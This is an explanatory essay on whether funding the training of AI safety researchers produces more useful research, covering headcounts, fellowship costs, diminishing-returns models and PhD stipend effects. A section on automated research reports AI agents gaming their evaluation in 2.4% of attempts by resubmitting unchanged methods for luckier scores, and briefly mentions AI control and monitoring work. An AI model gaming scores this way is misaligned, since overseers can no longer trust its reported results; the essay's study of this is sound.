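# Does paying to train more AI safety researchers produce more useful research?

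## Who does AI safety research and who pays to train them

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. One part of it, alignment research, studies how to build systems that pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. A small group of philanthropic funders, joined recently by AI companies, pays to train people for this work. They support doctoral students in machine learning, research fellowships of a few months, and shorter courses. They hope to get more useful research than the field would have produced without this funding. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because there is no agreed definition of who counts as a researcher.

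### What the work is, and who is qualified to do it

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, divides technical safety research in a fairly standard way. Some researchers design training methods meant to give a model safe goals, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they rate highly. Others work on scalable oversight, ways of supervising a model on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, and AI control researchers look for monitoring and restrictions that would work even if a model's goals were bad. Work on law, standards and international agreements is a separate branch, listed as non-technical in the headcounts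 below.

AI safety research has no clear boundary. Developers now use human feedback to train most of their leading models, so someone who improves the method may be doing safety research, product development or both.

"Qualified alignment researcher" has no agreed definition. Job titles are the easiest thing to count, but large AI companies give nearly everyone a title like "member of technical staff", and a university researcher can spend years on safety without having the word in their title. Publications are another measure and seem more objective. When Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, set up its Fellows Program for newcomers, it aimed for every fellow to finish with a first-authored or co-first-authored paper. But a paper takes time to appear, owes a lot to the supervisor, and may be of no use to anyone. A third measure is whom senior researchers would trust to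 lead a project. This is probably closest to what employers care about, but these judgements are private, they vary from one senior researcher to the next, and nobody has collected them. Counting jobs gives a field of a thousand people or more, and senior researchers would name some smaller, unknown number.

### How many there are

These headcounts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount split among part-timers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 forum post, counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) also put the total at about 400 (90% interval 200 to 1,000), three quarters of them technical. A 2025 follow-up to the 2022 post, by the same author, found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical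 FTEs, 1,100 in all.

The author lists every organisation that seems to work on AI safety and makes an informed guess at its number of full-time-equivalent staff from its staff page, LinkedIn entries and output. The 2025 lists included 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones.

Guesses of this kind can be too high or too low. Apart Research appeared twice on the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was listed with 10, though a researcher there counted about 18. The figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge rose from 5 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, and probably very little of that increase came from hiring. In 2022 the author found 21 research fellows on the centre's website, noted that many of them also worked elsewhere, and settled on 5. After the 2025 figure was listed, a member of the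 centre's staff objected that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The larger problem is that the count covers only organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations. This leaves out many Chinese groups and most academics who do such work in ordinary computer science departments. In a forum thread that Vaipan opened between the two counts, the author suspected that academia had grown faster than the new organisations and that the true number could be much higher. 80,000 Hours agrees that 1,100 may be too low and estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. It does not show how it reached that estimate, and it adds that not all of these people focus on the danger of AI systems seeking power.

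The author has also revised past years upward. The count of technical researchers for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 to more than 100. Part of the rise comes from organisations that the first search missed. The rest comes from the 2025 model's assumption that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company had only just started. The author concedes that the early values are too high. One reader, extrapolating from the past revisions, thought the current figure might also be too low by 50 to 100%.

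Backdating makes growth estimates unreliable because it inflates the early years and flattens the fitted trend, which comes out at 21% a year for technical FTEs. The apparent doubling from 300 to 600 FTEs between 2022 and 2025 reflects both hiring and better searching. The organisations on the 2025 technical list that already existed in 2022 add up to about 400 FTEs at their 2025 sizes. This series is therefore too weak to support the claim that training programmes doubled the field in three years.

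Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026, but there is one for four companies. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the big AI labs for their safety headcounts, got no figures, and turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that searches LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her March 2026 column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The 2025 lists had about 105 people at the first three and left out xAI. Most of the gap is probably due to Glass.ai's broader definition. It looked for anyone who might work on making AI safe for its users, including security staff, participants in bug bounty schemes and safety fellows on temporary contracts, so some trainees already count as staff.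 Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low. Anthropic said that its count of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. None of the companies offered a number of its own.

### How people get in

The slowest route is a PhD in machine learning, which takes about five years in the United States. The university normally covers tuition and pays the student a stipend in return for teaching or work on a supervisor's grant. If the student has an outside fellowship, it replaces some or all of this funding. Admission depends on promise in machine learning generally, and an interest in safety may not count. The length worries some funders. 80,000 Hours thinks very powerful systems could arrive before 2030, and a student who starts in the autumn of 2026 will finish around 2031, although she will be doing research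 for most of that time.

Research fellowships are much shorter. MATS, an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London, pairs each fellow with an established researcher for 12 weeks. The Anthropic Fellows Program first ran for six months and now lasts four. Anthropic sets the stipend and expects 40 hours a week. The notice on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page also gives the budget for compute, the computing power that experiments need. The totals in the table are simple multiplication.

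| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months |
| Stipend | $1,250 a week, about $15,000 in all | $3,850 a week, about $67,000 in all |
| Compute | $2,000 a week, about $24,000 in all | about $15,000 a month, $60,000 in all |
| Other support | housing, lunches and dinners, office, research manager | office, benefits |
| Extension | 6 to 12 months, over 80% of fellows admitted | possible |

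A place costs about $39,000 at MATS and $127,000 at Anthropic, excluding staff, buildings and, at MATS, housing and dinners. Neither figure includes the mentors' time, which may well be the largest cost. Most MATS fellows go on to the extension, so the typical stay there is closer to a year than to three months.

Many safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by one unpublished tally, though their formal requirements can be very light. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) notes that Anthropic asks for neither publications nor previous experience in machine learning. MATS also has tracks in governance, biological risk and founding new organisations, so not all of its alumni trained in alignment research.

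Courses and part-time programs are a step below the fellowships and last from a few days to a few months. BlueDot runs introductory courses, ARENA teaches the engineering skills that empirical research requires, and SPAR matches beginners with mentors for part-time projects. They usually pay no stipend, and they admit people whom MATS would turn down. Some funders also make career-change grants, which cover one person's living costs for some months of study or independent research. Grantmakers choose recipients based on their applications, and recipients have no cohort and often no mentor.

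Some people take more than one of these routes. Johannes Treutlein, one of the alumni on the MATS website, was a MATS fellow in 2022, then began a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. The fellowship, the doctoral programme and their funders could all list him as a success.

### Who pays

Universities and government science agencies pay most of the cost of doctoral study, whatever the topic. Far fewer funders give money specifically for AI safety. The largest philanthropic one, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so older documents about its grants use the old name. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and says it has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014. It probably accounts for well over half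 of philanthropic spending on AI safety, according to an observer's unaudited estimate. Other funders include Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants for a living, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

AI companies have a different interest, which is recruitment. Anthropic does not employ its fellows, but it hires safety researchers, and a four-month project is a good way to assess a candidate.

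### One student and one stipend

One example can introduce four terms that recur in arguments about whether paying to train AI safety researchers works. A student already has a university place for a PhD in machine learning, and her department will cover her tuition and pay her to teach. A philanthropic funder offers her $50,000 a year for five years (the figure is invented), on the understanding that she will work on AI safety.

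The counterfactual effect of the grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If the recipient had planned to work on safety all along, the $250,000 may change little beyond letting her teach less and perhaps finish sooner. If she would otherwise have spent those years making image generators faster, the grant adds up to five years of safety research. The funder can't observe both outcomes, so it has to guess. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that she would have worked on safety anyway, and ignores the hours she saves on teaching. The grant then adds an expected two years of safety research (40% of five), at $125,000 per added year instead of $50,000.

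When a grant pays for a student whom the department would have paid for anyway, the department will spend the money it saves on something else. This is called fungibility. If the department takes on a second student who also works on safety, the grant has supported more safety research than the funder knows. If the second student works on image generators, much of the grant has in effect gone to image generators. The same thing happens between donors. A small donor who gives to a programme that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have kept running has mostly saved Coefficient Giving some money.

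A trainee who graduates into a job on a safety team may displace someone else. If the runner-up was just as good, the team will do the same work it would have done without her, and the field gains nobody unless the runner-up finds another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty. The funder will still count her as one more graduate working in the field.

The marginal return is the value that the next researcher or the next dollar adds. Suppose a funder already supports twenty students who average two useful papers each. The twenty-first may be a weaker candidate, or every good supervisor may already be full. If she adds half a useful paper, the marginal return on funding her is half a paper. A funder deciding whether to support one more student needs to know the marginal return but usually knows only the average.

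Before it offers the stipend, the funder needs some reason to think the money will produce research that wouldn't happen otherwise. If it plans to offer a hundred more, it also has to ask when the field will have enough qualified people. Some years later, when the student has finished her thesis and found a job, the foundation will have to decide how much credit it can fairly take for her career when it reports to donors.

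## What one more researcher adds

How much the next student adds depends partly on how many people already do safety research. The first researchers in a field can choose the easiest and most important problems, so later ones have to take harder or less important problems, or work on the same problem as somebody else. Economists call this diminishing returns. Two simple curves describe it, with returns falling faster in one than in the other.

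### Two curves

On the logarithmic curve, the work of N researchers is worth k ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that sets the scale. Every doubling of N adds the same value, so going from 300 researchers to 600 adds as much as going from 600 to 1,200. One more researcher adds about k/N, which is half as much in a field of 600 as in a field of 300. If the forum headcounts of 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 were right, the value of adding one more researcher halved in three years.

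The other curve is a power curve, V = N^λ, with λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, returns would not diminish. At λ = 0.75, 10% more people produce 7.4% more output, and at λ = 0.5 they produce 4.9% more. The next researcher always adds λ times what the average researcher produces, so at λ = 0.5 a funder that judges by the average will expect twice what it gets. When the field doubles, the next researcher's contribution falls by 16% at λ = 0.75 and by 29% at λ = 0.5. The lower λ is, the closer this fall gets to the 50% on the logarithmic curve.

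The logarithmic curve comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who asked in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to set priorities among problems when nobody knows how hard they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a problem will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step. Raising the total effort from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then adds a one-in-three chance of success. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same chance but takes ten times as much additional work. A companion post extends the argument to a field with many different problems, where people tend to solve the easiest first.

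Cotton-Barratt calls the result a law of logarithmic returns, though only in the sense that Moore's law is a law. He has some evidence for it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, as you would expect if returns were logarithmic. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt admits that a shortage of easy targets may not fully explain it.

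The curve is a way of handling ignorance, and it fails when people know something about the problem. The Global Priorities Project's version of the first post gives the example of a task that includes 1,000 units of slow, predictable work. Nobody can finish that task with 500 units, so the early effort doesn't raise the chance of success. The curve may also be wrong for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the number of all contributors in mature fields, and with the square root in new ones. The square root is the power curve with λ = 0.5. It may be the better guess for AI safety, which is a young field, but the number of good contributors is a doubtful measure of progress.

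To use the curve for spending decisions, a funder also needs to know k. In medicine, a funder can work it out from budgets and life expectancy. If, as Cotton-Barratt supposes, medical research budgets grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% of extra resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. AI safety has no comparable measure, so k is unknown. A funder can conclude that adding a researcher to a field of 600 is worth half as much as adding one to a field of 300, but not whether either is worth $250,000.

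He also argues that if nobody does a piece of research now, somebody will probably do it later, so an extra researcher mostly brings results forward. In AI safety, a result that comes two years early could matter a great deal if dangerous systems arrive in those two years, and very little if they arrive much later.

### Where λ comes from

The power curve belongs to the economics of growth. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed an earlier model that made growth depend too strongly on the number of researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write his equation as

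growth rate of A = θ × A^−β × I^λ

where A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at that moment and θ sets the scale. The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find as knowledge builds up. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain a λ below 1 as duplicated effort, which they call "stepping on toes". Two researchers who don't know of each other may both discover the same improvement to inkjet printing, or several firms may race for one patent.

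N means different things in the two curves. Cotton-Barratt counts all the resources that have ever gone into a problem, and Jones counts the effort going in now. In a field that grows at a steady rate, the two rise together, so headcount can represent both. After a burst of hiring, it no longer can, because a field that doubles its staff overnight has done hardly any more research than it had the day before. A logarithmic curve drawn with headcounts will then exaggerate the fall in returns.

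Estimates of λ vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85. Jones and Williams calculated a lower bound of about 0.5 by multiplying a low figure for the rate of return on research and development (30%) by a low figure for research's share of output (2.2%), then dividing by productivity growth (1.25%). They distrusted Samuel Kortum's estimate of near 0.2 because it relied on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published studies and also found an average of around 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. Studies that measured research by the number of workers tended to find higher values.

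If λ is 0.2, 10% more researchers would produce only 1.9% more output, and the next researcher would add a fifth as much as the average researcher does. If λ is 0.75, the next researcher would add three quarters as much as the average.

Erdil and colleagues explain that estimates of λ are so unsettled because they require one data series for research effort and another for progress, and both are hard to get right. In computer chess, for example, effort could include only the people who write the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. It could also include the growth in computing power for experiments. Often no measure of effort explains the data better than λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect. Nobody believes this, but the data are too weak to rule it out.

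Both series are worse for AI safety, because past headcounts are unreliable and there is no accepted measure of progress. Paper counts include weak papers, and a model may do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is a better model. The economists' λ also includes the effect of patent races, which hardly exist in safety research. Some of what looks like duplication in safety research is useful, since a second team that repeats an experiment may discover that the first got it wrong. A funder who uses λ = 0.5 is choosing a convenient number in the middle of a wide range.

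### What the curves leave out

Both curves treat researchers as interchangeable. Suppose that out of 100 recruits, one produces work worth 500 units, nine produce 20 each, and ninety produce 1 each. The average is 7.7 units, but the typical recruit produces 1. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few people account for much of the total. A programme that trains ten of these recruits at random has a 90% chance of missing the top one, in which case its expected average is less than 3 units per recruit. One good or bad cohort is therefore poor evidence of how well the programme works.

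How well programmes select determines whether the next recruit resembles the average recruit or the typical one. If programmes can recognise stars in advance, they have already admitted them, and the 101st person is probably worth 1. If selection is close to a lottery, the 101st has the same small chance of being a star as everyone before and is worth 7.7 on average. A programme that recruits where others don't could also find outstanding people after the usual universities have little more to offer. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because of underdevelopment in China and India and barriers to women inventors.

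A researcher can also open a new line of work. If 300 people work on one set of problems and 5 on an equally important new set, then on the logarithmic curve the next person adds k/300 in the old area and k/5 in the new one, 60 times as much. The person who starts the new area makes later recruits more valuable, though this may not be visible in her own papers.

Evidence from the American economy gives reason to doubt that new research areas will fully make up for diminishing returns in old ones. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found a steep decline in research productivity within one line of work: doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity also fell across the whole economy, where the figures should include the benefit of entirely new products. Research effort there had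 grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. This measure is demanding because it counts progress in percentages, so a field that adds the same absolute amount every year will show falling productivity. AI safety may also get fresh problems more often than most industries, since each new generation of models can fail in ways that earlier ones did not.

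Some work does not go faster with more people. Suppose a project has one year of steps that must be done in order, plus nine person-years of work that a team can divide up. Three people would finish in four years, nine in two years, and ninety in about thirteen months. Safety researchers often have to wait for a long training run, or for a result they need before choosing what to try next, and a larger team waits just as long.

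A beginner also takes time from a better researcher. Suppose an hour of her mentor's own research is worth five of hers, and he gives her four hours a week. She then has to work 20 hours, half her week, just to replace the research he would have done. Many trainees probably don't make up for that during a short programme, and the field benefits later if they stay. The supply of mentors also limits how many beginners a field can take at once.

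Papers that nobody needed also take up other researchers' time. If 200 researchers each spend an hour finding out that a paper is no use, the field loses five working weeks. Peer review should catch these papers, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as overstretched and close to random. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A trainee who publishes mediocre work can therefore leave the field slightly worse off. Neither curve allows for this, because both rise with every person added.

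### Trainees who go on to advance capabilities

Some people who train in safety go on to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. If more powerful systems are more dangerous, these people may undo some of the good that the others do. Defenders of training programmes reply that training is worthwhile even if half the trainees go into capabilities, because it still lowers the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Their example, which uses invented numbers, begins with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If another 1,000 people train and half go each way, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. The defenders think that 50% is far too pessimistic.

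A better ratio doesn't show that a programme does more good than harm. Adding 1,000 safety researchers and 5,000 capabilities researchers would also improve the ratio, to 7.5 to 1, but hardly anyone who worries about AI would pay for that. A funder has to weigh the good done by the 500 extra safety researchers against the harm done by the other 500, and the result depends on the curve. The last column of the table gives the most harm that one unit of capabilities can do, relative to the good from one unit of safety, before the programme does more harm than good.

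| Curve for both fields | Safety gain (1,000 to 1,500) | Capabilities rise (10,000 to 10,500) | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns, V = N | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Square root, V = N^0.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Logarithmic, V = ln N | 0.405 | 0.049 | 8.3 |

The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1 in every row. On the logarithmic curve, the safety field gains ln 1.5 = 0.405 and the capabilities field gains ln 1.05 = 0.049. The programme then does more good than harm only if a 2.7-fold increase in the capabilities field (one log unit) does less than about 8 times as much harm as the same proportional increase in the safety field does good. Without diminishing returns, the safety field's small size gives no advantage, and the programme breaks even when a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

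Nobody has measured the harm, but we can roughly estimate it if it consists of lost time. Suppose that dangerous systems are ten years away and that the speed of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of its headcount. The extra 500 people speed it up by 2.5%, so the systems arrive about three months early. In exchange, the safety field has 1,500 people for nine years and nine months instead of 1,000 people for ten years. That looks like a good trade, and a better one if computing power matters more than headcount for capabilities, or if the AI companies would have hired someone equally good anyway. The second possibility also reduces the safety gain, because safety teams have other good candidates too.

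The trade gets worse if some of the safety work is really capabilities work, as research on human feedback can be. Methods that make today's models behave as intended could speed up the industry without helping with much more powerful models. If half of the 500 safety recruits do such work, the safety field gains ln 1.25 = 0.223 and the capabilities field gains ln 1.075 = 0.072, so the break-even harm falls from 8 to about 3.

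How trainees actually split between safety and capabilities work matters more than any of this. MATS reports that its alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 1,000 trainees split that way, the break-even harm on the logarithmic curve would be about 58, and the case for training would hold under most views of how dangerous capabilities research is. With a 50:50 split, the case would depend on exactly how dangerous it is, which nobody knows.

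A guess from inside MATS is that one new safety researcher of median ability offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, with 10 as another reasonable figure. On the logarithmic curve with these headcounts, 10 follows if a log unit of safety does as much good as a log unit of capabilities does harm. A figure of 100 requires safety to matter ten times as much per log unit, which may be right but doesn't follow from the headcounts.

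### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now also do some AI safety research, and two studies from the summer of 2026 differ widely on how much.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known alignment failures. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, where a model abandons the truth to agree with the user. (Chen did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so the paper came out of a training programme.) Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and get back a score from three to five public benchmarks. It never saw the test questions. Any method that made the model significantly worse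 at maths, general knowledge or following instructions was rejected.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top method beat the untrained model every time on a further benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to write down their ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48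 hours cost $960 plus the GPUs, and one eight-hour human idea costs $1,200.

The comparison between the humans and the agents was unfair, and Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The humans could not test an idea and improve it. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and more at stake, might also have done better than these 28. A second comparison is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no detectable difference. But both sets of agents had read the same published literature, most of it written by people.

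The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. A bigger limitation is that the set-up needs a benchmark. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks, or whether the approach would work on problems that nobody can score. In an early trial on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The 65% is impressive, but Sonnet was training the model to score well on that same audit.

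Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on problems without a score, using the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with only minor help from people, but their judgement was poor. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the same direction. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

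Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But they complained of basic errors, such as concluding from a few failed attempts that no method could work, and bias doesn't easily explain those complaints.

The main experiments in both studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so most of the difference probably comes from the task. People had already decided what counted as success in the first study, whereas the agents in the second had to decide for themselves and did so badly.

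Agents could become substitutes for beginners. A natural project for a fellowship of a few months is to take a known failure, try a new training method and report the benchmark results, which is very close to what the agents did for $4 an hour. If agents did the work of 2,400 researchers alongside 600 humans, the next human on the logarithmic curve would add k/3,000 instead of k/600. Newer models may also have better judgement, and a student who starts a PhD in 2026 will compete with the agents of 2031 after graduating. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with some newer models.

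Agents may instead make some people more valuable. In the first study, humans chose the ten failures, selected and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules against cheating. This work grows as agents produce more methods. Suppose agents produce 150 results a week and one person can properly check ten. Each checker then adds ten reliable results a week, so returns don't diminish until there are fifteen checkers.

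Careful checking matters because bad alignment research can look convincing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a risk even if AI systems don't deliberately sabotage the research. Much of alignment research, they say, consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and the results may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe.

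AI systems might also take over the checking. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer can recognise a good one or rejects everything. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

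For now, the evidence suggests that a new researcher adds more if they can set problems and judge results, which most trainees can't do yet. Trainees usually learn this by working through routine projects, which agents now do cheaply. A funder that wants more people able to check research may have to pay for those projects as training, even when the results are worth very little.

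## How a PhD stipend can change the amount of safety research

A PhD stipend adds to safety research only if it changes what the student does, either by getting her to enrol or by moving her to a safety topic. She then has to finish the degree, stay in safety research and do good work, without displacing somebody equally good.

### The chain as a formula

A funder can give each step a probability and multiply:

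added research years = C × F × S × G × N × Y

The table continues the example of the student who gets $50,000 a year for five years and had a 60% chance of working on safety anyway. It defines every letter except Y, which is the number of years she works after graduating. All the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Probability (invented) | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| C: the grant changes her enrolment or her topic | 0.40 | 0.40 |
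| F: she finishes | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| S: she stays in safety research | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| G: her work is good | 0.50 | 0.102 |
| N: she displaces nobody equally good | 0.50 | 0.051 |

If she works for ten years, the grant adds 0.51 years of good research, at about $490,000 per added year. That is about a twentieth of the career the funder hoped for, because the steps combine to shrink the result even though none looks hopeless on its own.

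Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A funder may know that 60% of its graduates stay in safety research. But most of those graduates would have worked on safety without the grant, and they are probably more committed than the students the grant persuaded. If only 40% of the persuaded students stay, S is 0.4 and the grant adds 0.34 years.

Some steps also leave more room for improvement than others. Getting every student to finish would raise the total by 18%. Choosing students with a 20% chance of working on safety without the grant, instead of 60%, would double the total if the grant persuaded everyone who wouldn't otherwise do so. However, these students may leave sooner.

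The formula leaves out the research she does as a student, which doesn't depend on whether she graduates, stays or displaces anyone later. Counting it adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1 year, or half a year if a student gets half as much done as a graduate. Even half a year is about as much as the formula gives for the ten years after graduation.

G is the crudest variable because it classes every career as either good or useless, when a few people probably account for much of the total output. A funder with a firm opinion of a candidate could replace G with the candidate's expected output divided by an average researcher's, which may be more than 1.

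C can even be negative. Suppose a strong candidate could start at a safety organisation next month, but does a PhD instead because somebody offers to pay for it. The field loses some research now, and gets a better-trained researcher in five years if all goes well.

### Who would have paid otherwise

PhD students in machine learning rarely need a philanthropist's money to live on. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) cites a 2018 survey of doctoral students in American science and engineering, in which 36% were research assistants and 21% were teaching assistants. An outside stipend often replaces the pay from these jobs, so much of the money is fungible.

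Funders have sometimes openly welcomed students who already had funding. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) invited machine learning students to apply to Open Philanthropy for a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for expenses, for up to five years. Students with existing funding could also apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them. For *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014) interviewed administrators at universities that host fellows of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science outside medicine. The administrators said the fellowships freed money for other students.

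When a stipend replaces money that someone else would have paid a student, its effect on the amount of safety research depends on who saves that money. Suppose the student would have done the same research anyway, and the savings pay for one more student. If the savings go to a large department where one in twenty students works on safety (a hypothetical share), the stipend adds a twentieth of a safety student on average. If they go to an adviser who runs a safety group and would have paid the student from a research grant, the stipend probably adds one full safety student. A funder could therefore learn a lot about a stipend's likely effect by asking each applicant who would otherwise pay her and what they would do with the savings.

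### When the stipend changes the topic

A stipend gives a teaching assistant more time, so she may finish more experiments, but she could probably choose her own topic before. A research assistant usually works on a project that her adviser has promised to another sponsor, and her thesis tends to develop from that project. If the project isn't about safety, a stipend can change her topic, provided she wants to work on safety and her adviser is willing to let her leave the project.

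Some evidence suggests that fellowships give students this freedom. NSF fellows told Bartolone and colleagues that they had more choice of research project than similar applicants who didn't get the fellowship. Fellows also kept working with their advisers. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that the award raised the chance of publishing with the adviser by about 4 percentage points, but a joint paper doesn't show who chose the subject.

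The adviser also has to be able to help. In an online question session with the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), one participant said that a student doing safety research in an ordinary PhD programme is more or less an independent researcher, and one manager thought it was hard for people to do great work independently. In Graddy-Reed and colleagues' survey of NSF fellows and advisers, one fellow said that their department didn't support the proposal and that the experience felt isolating, while one adviser said a fellow had helped the lab branch out in a new direction. If a student draws her adviser into safety research, the funder gets far more than one thesis, but the formula doesn't count the adviser's work.

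The timing of an award also matters. The anthropologist John Hawks argues in *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation grant* that an award in the second year of graduate school ties a student more closely to the mentor who helped her write the proposal. An award in the last year of college comes before she has chosen a programme, and may bring her in from another field. This suggests making safety funding offers before students choose an adviser, when they can still go to a university where somebody works on safety.

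A stipend may also affect whether a student enrols at all, though lack of money is often not the obstacle. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had often seen AI PhD programmes reject extremely talented applicants who would surely have got an offer a few years earlier. A stipend won't help if advisers have no time for another student, but it may if an adviser has time and lacks only the money. If the student takes a place that would have gone to someone else, the safety field still gains unless that person would also have worked on safety.

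### What it costs to move an established scientist

Redirecting a scientist who already has a laboratory and a list of publications costs far more. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued calls for research on narrow topics, such as paediatric brain tumours. Each call came with $2 million to $3 million. Myers used a text-matching algorithm to score how close each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied.

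Scientists mostly applied for topics close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's paper, being among the closest 1% had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The size of the budget mattered much less. Myers estimated that the average scientist valued staying one standard deviation closer to past work as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the price of a shift of that size at an extra $1 million a year.

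One standard deviation is a small change in research direction. The appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* describes a hypothetical scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. It gives three possible next projects that span two standard deviations, and all of them are still about viruses. *Scientist led or mission oriented* cites an estimate from Myers (2019) that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is a common amount of change in the data.

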